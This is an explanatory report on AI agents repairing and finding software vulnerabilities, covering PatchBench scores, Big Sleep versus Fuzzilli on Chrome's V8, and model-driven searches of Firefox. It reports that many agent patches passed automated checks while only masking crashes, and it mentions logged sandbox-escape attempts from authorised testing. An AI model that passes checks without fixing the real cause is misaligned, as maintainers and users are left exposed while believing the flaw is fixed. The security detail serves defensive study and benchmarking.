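Shen and colleagues built PatchBench after seeing how well agents did on an older test, SEC-bench. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks, but each patch only had to stop the program crashing on one input. Codex changed a function on the crash trace in 81% of its patches. When the developers had fixed the flaw outside the crash trace, Codex still changed a function on it in 64% of cases.

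The other concern was that the models had memorised published fixes. The researchers see a sign of this in the patches from three agents, about a quarter of which were nearly identical to the developers' own. Memorisation seems plausible, but the similarity doesn't prove it, because some fixes, such as adding a missing length check, can be written in only a few ways.

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In every task, the correct fix belongs in a function that doesn't appear on the crash trace, so an agent can't succeed by patching whatever the trace lists. The researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of the program, then renamed variables and rearranged the surrounding code so that a memorised fix would no longer fit. They checked each reference fix by hand, dropped tasks where the developers' fix had missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the remaining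 fixes.

A patch must pass checks for security and correct behaviour. For security, fuzzers generate variations on the original crashing input, typically a few dozen per flaw, and none may trigger a memory error in the program the agent patched. For correct behaviour, the researchers compare that program with a version that contains the reference fix. Harmless inputs must produce the same output in both and cause no new memory errors, and the agent's version must pass every project test that the reference version passes.

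| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Passes security checks | Passes behaviour checks | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
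| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The three best agents stopped nearly every crash but properly repaired fewer than six flaws in ten. Judging patches only by whether they stop the original crash would inflate the average score by a factor of 1.83 and rank the agents in the wrong order. For example, GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

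Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $15 per task increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and a limit of $25 brought no further gain. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 were incomplete local guards like the one in mruby. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause is some distance from the crash, so the 59% is not the share of all vulnerabilities that agents can repair. The photo viewer's missing comparison, for example, would not have qualified. The September scores could already be too low for current models, since GPT-6 Astra has overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's simulated network, though repair may not have improved as much. However, the checks were slightly too lenient. When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed every check, they found that 7.1% left part of the cause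 in place.

### More ordinary flaws, and many wrong patches

Team Atlanta's March 2026 comparison used the 63 planted flaws from the DARPA final, most of which are more routine than those in PatchBench. The team tested ten combinations of four harnesses and five models. Each agent received the program, a crashing input and the crash report, and had up to three attempts per flaw. Automatic checks confirmed that the patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. Team members then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

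The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71%, and the weakest about 36. The 2025 baseline, which Zhang and colleagues measured with Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 33. Their figure pools three runs, while each newer combination had only one, so the improvement is probably somewhat larger than it looks.

Even for the best combinations, about one in five of the patches that passed all the automatic checks was wrong, and for the weakest it was about two in five. The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of mistake, and some belonged to more than one type. The most common mistake, found in 55 patches, was changing or breaking what the program normally does. One such patch added a needed check but made the function return early, which skipped the work that should have followed. Thirty-eight patches treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 had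 a check that was missing or too weak.

Agents made some mistakes because they didn't know how a project treats its data. In one Wireshark flaw, the program relied on a length in the incoming network packet, which an attacker controls. Many agents' patches still used that length. A Wireshark developer would presumably know which of the program's length functions to trust, but the crash report doesn't show the difference.

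Team Atlanta had several agents write patches, then gave another agent a handful that had passed the automatic checks and asked it to choose the best. Its choices generally matched or beat the best single agent's results, and three candidates were about as useful as ten. A patch that only hides a crash may be easier to recognise beside one that fixes the cause.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness in Team Atlanta's test, but all four harnesses there were general coding tools. PatchBench included a wider range, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the benchmark's tasks in Codex but only 29.6% in RoboDuck. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were built for the DARPA contest, yet all three did worse than the best general coding agents running the same models. Shen and colleagues attribute Atlantis's result partly to fixed procedures that once made up for weaker models. One of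 its agents, for instance, can change only one function per patch. A purpose-built harness had helped on the university network, where there was far more work to organise. A repair agent starts with a crash and a clear test of whether the crash still happens, so a purpose-built harness probably helps less.

Zhang and colleagues spent $119.53 in model fees on Claude Code's attempts to fix the 63 flaws in the 2025 baseline. Reviewing the patches cost more, because it took a person-week.

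### What maintainers accept

Maintainers can accept an incorrect patch, or reject a correct one because it is hard to read, doesn't fit the project's plans or solves a problem they don't think is worth solving. Acceptance is therefore a different measure from correctness, but it matters because a patch protects users only after a maintainer accepts it.

Maintainers accept many security changes written by coding agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents had submitted on GitHub. Maintainers merged 68% of the security-related ones in Python and 51% in Rust, which had the lowest rate among the ten most common languages.

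In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, in which expert engineers use models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for flaws in open-source projects and then work with the maintainers on fixes. The engineers checked every security finding before a maintainer saw it, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and corrected severity ratings. OpenAI considers this step essential because its models still produce many false positives.

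The first week covered 19 projects, including Python, the Go programming language and curl. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 64 pull requests, 37 of them already merged, and 51 public issue reports, 19 of which had led to fixes. Many of the changes were tests, scanning tools or features that maintainers had been meaning to add, and Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes.

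Project maintainers, rather than the model or the visiting engineers, wrote nine of the 37 merged patches in Trail of Bits' itemised list (2026). The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote eight of them after receiving private reports, and merged all eight within hours. A maintainer of another project wrote the ninth. The Go project asked for reports without patches. Some expert teams, then, would rather receive a clear, accurate report and write the fix themselves.

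A later running tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. The programme had produced patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had merged 472, or 70%. The other 207 are all listed as still open, so the 70% is not an acceptance rate. Either maintainers had rejected no patches, or the tally leaves out rejected ones. The remaining 1,376 confirmed issues, two-thirds of the total, had no patch yet, which fits the company's view that finding flaws has become the easy part.

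The maintainers quoted on the same page are enthusiastic. One writes that the patches worked and needed only minor changes, while other AI-generated reports were usually based on a misunderstanding of the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, so they don't show what a typical maintainer thinks. The quotations also describe work that a model did with specialists who spent a full week on each codebase.

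Serious flaws can take much longer. Calif, a security company in the programme, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical vulnerability in PHP, a language that runs many websites. In its October update, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on that flaw and another by maintainers, researchers and security companies. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release.

### The missing human comparison

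None of these studies had human engineers repair the same flaws. Only automated systems competed in the DARPA final. In Team Atlanta's test, people judged the patches but didn't write any for comparison. PatchBench compares agents with a fix based on the developers' own, but nobody recorded how long the developers took or how many attempts they made.

In a discussion that DARPA published, Kathleen Fisher called $152 per task very cheap compared with the time a person would need. She may well be right, but the contest didn't measure how long a person would take. DARPA reports that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* cites the closest human figure, from a 2021 study in which the median time from an OSS-Fuzz report to a verified fix was 5.3 days and 10% of flaws remained unfixed after 90 days. But those times include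 weekends, other work and the wait before anyone opened the report, so an engineer might have spent 20 minutes on the fix itself.

The quality of human patches is just as uncertain. Shen and colleagues found that some of the developers' security fixes had missed the cause, and they excluded those tasks, which is partly why the reference fixes score 100%. Nobody knows how many ordinary engineers' patches would pass the same checks, particularly the requirement that the program's output match the reference version's exactly.

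PatchBench would be a reasonable starting point for a direct trial, since engineers could work on its tasks with the same tools and the researchers could check their patches the same way. The result would depend partly on which engineers took part. mruby's maintainers would probably suspect the compiler early, while a skilled engineer new to the project might start in the virtual machine, as the agent did.

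## Chrome's JavaScript engine: a language model beside an expert-built fuzzer

V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. Google tests it heavily because those programs can come from anyone. Since April 2026, Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that specialists built for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep, Google's agent, have both searched V8's new code automatically. Groß compared what they found between April and September. No human team took part, but Fuzzilli is built on years of expert knowledge about JavaScript engines, so it is harder to beat than a general-purpose tool. Groß has a stake in the result because he is the first author of *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023), the academic paper on the fuzzer, and Google runs both systems.

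Many V8 flaws come from optimizations for speed. V8 translates frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the page is running, and its compiler leaves out checks it determines are unnecessary. For example, if it determines that a program will only access items within a ten-item list, it may drop the check that the requested item exists. When that determination is wrong, the page can read or write memory beyond the list.

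Fuzzilli builds programs in its own simplified language and then translates them into JavaScript, because altering JavaScript text at random would mostly produce programs that V8 rejects immediately. *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing* (Smith, 2023) illustrates this language with steps such as creating a list and calling a method on it. Fuzzilli can also inspect the objects in a running program to create better tests, a technique that Groß and Smith presented in a conference talk.

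Big Sleep first looked for variants of known flaws, because Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, thought the models of the time were better at that than at open-ended searching. The team tried this on recent changes to the SQLite database, and Big Sleep found an exploitable buffer overflow in code not yet officially released. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could not find the same flaw with traditional fuzzing, but they still thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective. Two years later, V8 provided a good test of that view.

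### Three counts, two winners

Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, with a prompt to review new changes and write a test case for any flaw it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß started the count in April because Big Sleep's automatic runs on V8 began then.

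| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many configuration and integration problems. In one case, a mechanism that should have blocked unsafe settings didn't yet work properly. The problems were real bugs, but they had little effect on Chrome users' security. Counting only reports labelled as vulnerabilities removes 78% of Big Sleep's total and 44% of Fuzzilli's, which puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

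That lead is misleading too, because many reports describe the same flaw. ClusterFuzz identifies duplicates mainly by where the program crashed, and one flaw can cause crashes in slightly different places. On May 11 it filed a Fuzzilli report and assigned it to an engineer, then closed it later that day because the test case no longer caused a crash. No developer had acted on that report, and most likely someone had just fixed the flaw in response to a different one.

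For the last row, Groß therefore counted only reports that were referred to by at least one code fix and were not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. These criteria removed 79% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities and 53% of Big Sleep's. The percentages are not false-alarm rates, because a duplicate can describe a real flaw.

Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, and a gap of eight could easily be chance. That is still impressive for Big Sleep, which had only just gone into regular use on V8 and was competing with a mature specialist tool. The count treats all vulnerabilities alike, so it doesn't show which system prevented more harm.

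### Did they find the same flaws?

Two systems can find a similar number of flaws without finding the same ones. When Groß looked in the bug tracker for flaws that both Big Sleep and Fuzzilli had found, he got an overlap of 25%. He warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that after one system reports a flaw, engineers may fix it before the other has a chance to report it.

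Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both systems could have found, and got an overlap of about 60%. This is probably a better guide to what the systems can do than the lower figure, which reflects what they contributed over those six months. However, as in other tests on old flaws, the model may have been recalling published fixes.

Even at 60%, a substantial share of the flaws was within reach of only one system. Groß recommends that software makers use both methods.

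Some of the differences follow from how the tools work. Fuzzilli depends on a visible failure, and a broken check meant to block unsafe settings may not crash anything. Models can look for mismatches between what code does and what it is supposed to do. When Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find such logic bugs, the simplest methods worked best. Groß and Smith also say that concurrency flaws, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, remain hard to find by fuzzing.

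Code behind many conditions is also hard for fuzzers to reach. Smith's slides include a tiny program that crashes only if one number is 42 and another is 43. A fuzzer can trigger the crash by meeting one condition at a time, while a model can read both numbers in the code. Conditions in real programs can be far more complicated. Nogikh and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller*, report that fuzzers have trouble reaching deep parts of the Linux kernel even with exact descriptions of its interfaces.

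Fuzzers have the advantage of speed and can try millions of variations a second, including combinations nobody would have suspected. In Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, agents were good at producing complicated valid inputs, such as a ZIP archive with a malicious file inside, while the fuzzer was good at varying inputs quickly. Seven flaws in the team's benchmark turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together.

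The flaws may also differ in how dangerous they are. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports a wider Google analysis in which flaws found by AI were more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. This difference could partly reflect which software people choose to scan with AI.

### How many flaws did both miss?

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both systems missed, by the method that biologists use on fish, called capture–recapture:

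estimated total = (first count × second count) / number found by both

The counts here are 45 and 37, and their product is 1,665. The number found by both is less clear, because Groß's summary gives the overlap as 25% without stating what it is 25% of. There are three natural readings, and they give quite different answers:

| If the 25% is a share of | Found by both | Estimated total | Missed by both |
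|---|---|---|---|
| all flaws that either system found | 16 | 102 | 36 |
| Big Sleep's 45 flaws | 11 | 148 | 77 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 flaws | 9 | 180 | 107 |

If the overlap were 60%, the same three readings would give totals of 54, 62 and 75 flaws, with only 3 to 15 missed. This is a rough check, since the 60% comes from a different set of vulnerabilities. But based on the published figures, the two systems might have missed almost no flaws, or more than they found.

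The duplicate filter adds to the uncertainty. When both systems report the same flaw, an engineer may mark the later report as a duplicate, and the system that submitted it then loses credit for a flaw it found.

A bigger problem is that the two searches are unlikely to be independent, which can greatly distort the estimate. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard. Two searchers each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 45. On average, they have 32.5 flaws in common, 32 of them easy. The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 flaws, instead of the actual 100.

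Now suppose the searchers have opposite strengths. One finds 80% of the first 50 flaws and 10% of the rest, and the other does the reverse. Each still finds 45, but they have only 8 in common, and the estimate rises to 253.

Both effects are probably present in V8. Some flaws are easy for almost any searcher to find, while others suit a fuzzer or a model. Groß's warning about the 25% suggests that the estimates in the table are too high, but they could also be too low if many flaws were nearly impossible for either system to find. Outsiders were still finding usable flaws. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW used one in V8's compiler in an August attack on Chrome, though Google's systems may also have found it.

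### Three models with almost nothing in common

Models disagree a lot with one another, which is more surprising than their disagreement with a fuzzer, a very different kind of tool. In November 2026 the security company Echo gave the same three open-source projects to Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from Z.ai, with the same harness and checking process. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 potential issues.

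Only one of the 121 findings turned up in all three models' searches. Two models found another 20, and just one model found each of the remaining 100. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project. GLM-5.3 found some issues that the other two missed, even though its search cost about $22, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Mythos.

The overlap between models also allows a rough capture–recapture estimate here. The three models found about 48 issues each on average, and each pair shared about 8. If their totals were similar, the estimate is around 300 issues in all, of which the models together found about 40%. Any false alarms that passed the checks would probably come from only one model, which would make the models' findings look more different and the estimate too high.

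Echo's checks also leave some doubt about how much these issues matter. The models rated 45% of them high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation. The models disagreed about one issue in a package with more than 350 million monthly downloads. GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Mythos rated it high and GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behaviour. Testing showed it was low severity.

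Echo sells software with known vulnerabilities removed, so it benefits if customers believe that one scanner isn't enough. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a similar experience from a maintainer with nothing to sell. pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs, as a hobby. He had already fixed everything that OpenAI's system found earlier in the year when he received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner. He tested them all and saw no false positives. This doesn't measure how much the two scanners' findings overlap, because he had already removed the flaws the first one found, but the first search had clearly missed a great deal.

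Low overlap also occurs among human experts. Most of the 49 vulnerabilities that the ten professionals found on the university network were each found by only one or two people.

### Running the same model again

Part of the disagreement in Echo's test may come from variation between runs, since the same model can find different flaws each time it runs. Mitchell mentions no repeat runs that would separate this variation from differences between models.

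In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured this variation using 95 published vulnerabilities that AISLE's analyser had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They gave ten small, inexpensive models the vulnerable versions of the code and told them which files to examine. Each model made four passes, with and without a short briefing on the code, written beforehand by a model. A larger model judged the reports and gave credit only to those that correctly identified the code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

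The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities over four passes. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four, so a one-off scan understates what a model can do. The briefing had little effect on the number of vulnerabilities found, but it increased the number of reports someone would have to review.

These results also show how far repeated runs are from independent. On average, a model found about 53% of the vulnerabilities in four passes, and so about 36% in one. If every vulnerability were equally hard and every pass independent, four passes would find

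1 − (1 − 0.36)^4 ≈ 83%

The actual figure was 30 percentage points lower, because the passes kept finding many of the same vulnerabilities and missing the same others. In their statistical analysis, Simecek and colleagues also found that repeated passes were more alike than independent ones would be, even after allowing for the difficulty of each vulnerability and the strength of each model. Two runs of one model would therefore be a bad basis for a capture–recapture estimate. Maintainers also see the result of this similarity. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) links duplicate reports on curl to several people running the same tools.

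Using several models found slightly more vulnerabilities than running one model repeatedly. One pass from each of the four leading models found an average of 68, three more than four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. The researchers chose those four after seeing how well they did, so the gain may be overstated. Mixing models had a clearer advantage in cost. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the four luna passes cost $128.

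The type of code mattered more. The median model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript projects but only 31% of those in C, where the evidence for a flaw is often spread across many functions. V8 is written mostly in C++, which is closely related to C, so the 31% figure is probably more relevant to small models working on a browser engine.

In HoF-Bench, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 vulnerabilities when they had the briefing. That is far more agreement than in Echo's test, where three models shared one issue in 121, most likely because the models in HoF-Bench were told where to look. The files for each task had a median of only 911 lines in total, whereas one of Echo's projects had more than 80,000. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from which code they choose to examine closely.

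Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) supports this explanation. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried five models on two vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, and none succeeded without extremely revealing hints. HoF-Bench's 68% thus measures how well a cheap model recognises a flaw in a few suspicious files, and the model would probably find fewer flaws if it had to search a whole project.

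The benchmark has other limits. It measures recall but not precision, nobody checked the automated judge's decisions by hand, and the models may have seen the published vulnerabilities in training. The paper acknowledges that everyone who worked on it was employed by or affiliated with AISLE.

AISLE also uses the results in its marketing. In *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, Vlcek contrasts the 68% with 12.1% for the best traditional scanner and argues that customers should make AI their main source of findings rather than add it to their existing scanners. But the benchmark contains only flaws that AISLE's analyser found, often in projects whose developers had already spent years fixing what the older scanners caught.

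## Firefox: flaws that models found in heavily tested code

Firefox is a harder test than HoF-Bench because it has thousands of files and the flaws models found there in 2026 were new. Experienced security engineers at Mozilla, which makes the browser, also checked the findings and knew what people and fuzzers had found before.

### Before the models

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes decades of extensive fuzzing, static analysis and regular security review of Firefox. An internal red team, which attacks Mozilla's own product, built many of the automated tools. Outsiders could also earn bounties for reporting flaws, through a programme that grew out of Netscape's and that Mozilla calls the longest-running of its kind.

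Mozilla also limits what an attacker can do with a single flaw by running each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. Mozilla admits in *The zero-days are numbered* that nobody in the industry expected to remove every exploitable flaw. The realistic aim was to make attacks so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Fuzzers covered some parts of the browser much better than others, and finding what they missed took scarce experts who could reason through the source code.

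Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Figures that Anthropic published later imply that a little over 70 of that year's fixes were for high-severity bugs, or only about six a month.

Mozilla rates a flaw as high-severity if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A moderate flaw would be just as serious but requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim. A low-severity flaw is a nuisance, such as a harmless crash. Critical flaws meet the same technical standard as high ones, but are already public or ones that attackers are known to use.

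Mozilla's engineers generally don't build an exploit before they rate a flaw. If a sanitizer reports a dangerous type of memory error, they rate the flaw as high severity because they assume a determined attacker could exploit it. This saves time and avoids dismissing a dangerous flaw, but some flaws rated as high severity may be useless to an attacker.

### Claude Opus 4.6: 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks

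Anthropic's researchers ran the first of the large searches early in 2026. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that they began by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but the researchers couldn't tell how many it remembered from its training, so they moved on to the current version of the browser.

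The researchers started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which they could study separately from the rest of the code. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when something else may be stored there. One researcher confirmed the flaw in the latest Firefox on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues then checked it again. They sent Mozilla a description and a patch that the model had written. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine.

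The researchers describe only one part of their harness in any detail, a trusted tool called a task verifier that lets the agent check whether its latest attempt worked.

Mozilla's engineers soon asked for all the findings in bulk, including crashes that Anthropic hadn't checked by hand and that might not be security flaws, so Mozilla took on most of the triage. Anthropic went on to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports in all. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs and rated 14 of the flaws high-severity. The other 90 reports described ordinary bugs.

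The precision of this search was about 20% (22 of 112) if only vulnerabilities count as valid findings, and close to 100% if any real bug counts, since Mozilla describes the other 90 as bugs too. Each report came with a small test case that reproduced the problem, which let Mozilla's engineers confirm it quickly and start landing fixes within hours. By early March they had fixed more than 100 of the bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). They wrote their own patches for the vulnerabilities, although Anthropic had supplied suggestions.

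Many of the less serious findings were failed assertions. An assertion is a check that stops a program when something supposedly impossible happens. Fuzzers find many failed assertions, but Mozilla also reports classes of logic error that its fuzzers had not found before.

Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Claude found more high-severity bugs in two weeks than the rest of the world typically reports in two months. That fits the 2025 rate of about six a month. Anthropic also states that 22 vulnerabilities is more than anyone reported in any single month of 2025, which seems to conflict with Mozilla's figure of 20 to 30 security bugs fixed in a typical month. The figures probably differ because Mozilla grouped many of the bugs its own staff found under a single CVE, so there were fewer CVEs than bugs.

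Opus 4.6 was much worse at turning these flaws into attacks than at finding them. Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two working exploits, both in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox.

### Mythos Preview: 271 vulnerabilities in one release

Mozilla ran the next search itself. Its engineers had tried earlier models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on risky parts of the code, but got too many false positives for the method to be practical. After Anthropic's reports arrived in February, the engineers built a harness on top of the machines and software they already used for fuzzing. Its agents could write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, and discard the suspicion if nothing happened.

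The engineers first had Opus 4.6 look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, while they watched its work in a terminal and adjusted the prompts. When that went well, they ran many copies in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file. They kept the basic instruction very simple, telling the model that there was a bug in this part of the code and asking it to find the bug and build a test case.

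More of the work went into the surrounding pipeline, which chose the files to search, removed findings that Mozilla already knew about and passed the rest to the right engineers. Mozilla considers this pipeline specific to each project, and building its own took a lot of discussion with the people receiving the reports. Mozilla had already found dozens more vulnerabilities by the time of its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). When Anthropic gave Mozilla an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the engineers added it to the existing pipeline.

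Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this search. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Many were sandbox escapes, which help only an attacker who already controls the process that displays a website. The agent was allowed to rewrite the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox when looking for these, because such an attacker could do the same. Mozilla's bounty programme has similar rules for human researchers.

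The public list of fixes had far fewer than 271 entries because most of the flaws were grouped into three large entries. Those entries contained 316 bugs, since they also included findings from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. OODA Loop's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the release credited only three flaws directly to the model and suggested that many of the rest were minor, but Mozilla rated two-thirds of the 271 as high severity. The three credited flaws came from earlier Anthropic reports and were not among the 271.

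Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April altogether. It split the last 111 of its own findings only "roughly" into thirds, so three of these figures are approximate:

| Source of the finding | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
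| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Models in Mozilla's pipeline therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the fixes. The figure in each of the last two rows is also larger than the usual monthly total for 2025, so part of the jump in April must have come from people working harder than usual. Some of the outsiders were presumably using models too, since Mozilla had just changed its bounty rules in response to the growing volume of AI-assisted reports.

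### A table cell with too many rows

Mozilla published short descriptions of twelve of the flaws. One was in the code that lays out tables on a web page. The page's author can set how many rows a table cell spans, so 3 makes the cell three rows tall. A value of 0 makes the cell continue to the end of its section of the table.

Firefox stored a table cell's height in rows as a 16-bit number, which can be at most 65,535. If a page's author asked for more, the browser reduced the number to 65,535. But if the author wrote 0, Firefox calculated the height from the number of rows in the table without applying the limit. A height of 65,537 would then be stored as 1, and the layout code would use the wrong height.

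Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years. Triggering it requires both a height of zero and an enormous table, and fuzzers usually favor small inputs that run quickly. Code coverage feedback would also do little to guide a fuzzer toward larger tables, because adding the 40,000th row runs much the same code as adding the 39,999th.

Finding this flaw by reading the code takes only a few steps of reasoning. An agent assigned to this file would probably have noticed the 16-bit field and checked what kept the number in range. It would have found the limit on the value a page's author can write, then looked for heights that came from somewhere else, which happens when the author writes zero. A very small test page that added rows until the count overflowed was enough to confirm the flaw.

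A patient engineer reading the same lines could have worked this out, but some of the other published flaws were much harder to find. One had lasted 15 years in the element that labels a group of form fields, and triggering it involved limits on nested function calls, custom properties attached to objects, and the routine that frees unused memory. For another, the agent had to imitate a malicious DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. A third let a sandboxed process send an image for the more privileged part of Firefox to decode, and finding it required recognising that the privileged part shouldn't have trusted the sender.

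Mozilla picked the twelve findings to cover different parts of the browser and calls the selection somewhat arbitrary, so they may well be more interesting than average.

The logs also contained many failed attempts by the models to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Outside researchers had previously escaped this way, so Mozilla had frozen the prototypes in the privileged process.

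### The work that remained for people

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Others built the pipeline, triaged reports, tested fixes or managed the releases, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. It does not say how much of the patching models did. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that by November Mozilla was using models to fix security bugs as well as to find them. In its summary of a talk by Sylvestre Ledru, a director of engineering at Mozilla, Pass the SALT's *Firefox & security LLM* (2026) says that models can speed up some security work, but that people must review the results and fit them carefully into existing practice.

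Mozilla has not said what share of the Mythos findings its engineers rejected, or what the search cost. The 271 are only the findings that survived, so we can't use them to calculate a precision figure to compare with the 112 reports from Anthropic. A harness that discards anything it can't reproduce should produce few false alarms, and Mozilla's enthusiasm suggests that it did, but a team could be equally enthusiastic if one report in ten, or even one in three, were a false alarm.

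Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thinks that the technology favours defenders if they can get patches to users quickly. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that delay is risky, because a freely downloadable model could work out attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Mozilla has released new versions of Firefox more often since September.

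### GPT-6 Cyber: 81 more high-severity flaws

In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI's researchers prepared the evidence and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), and Mozilla also received suggested fixes. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. That result is useful because models have often judged severity poorly. But OpenAI reported only the higher severity ratings that held up, so there is no way to tell how often the model was wrong.

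Neither report describes the harness, how long the search took or how many findings Mozilla rejected. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that all the figures come from OpenAI, although the severity ratings are Mozilla's.

Firefox 159 came out in late October with 167 security fixes. *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (TecStudio, 2026) attributes all of them to OpenAI's tools in its headline. That probably overstates the tools' share, unless they also found about as many less serious flaws as high-severity ones. Comparing the number of CVEs in this release with the number in Firefox 150 may also be misleading because, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain, Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its staff find, where it used to group them.

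High-severity flaws are the best common measure of the three searches:

| Model | Who ran the search | Vulnerabilities | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
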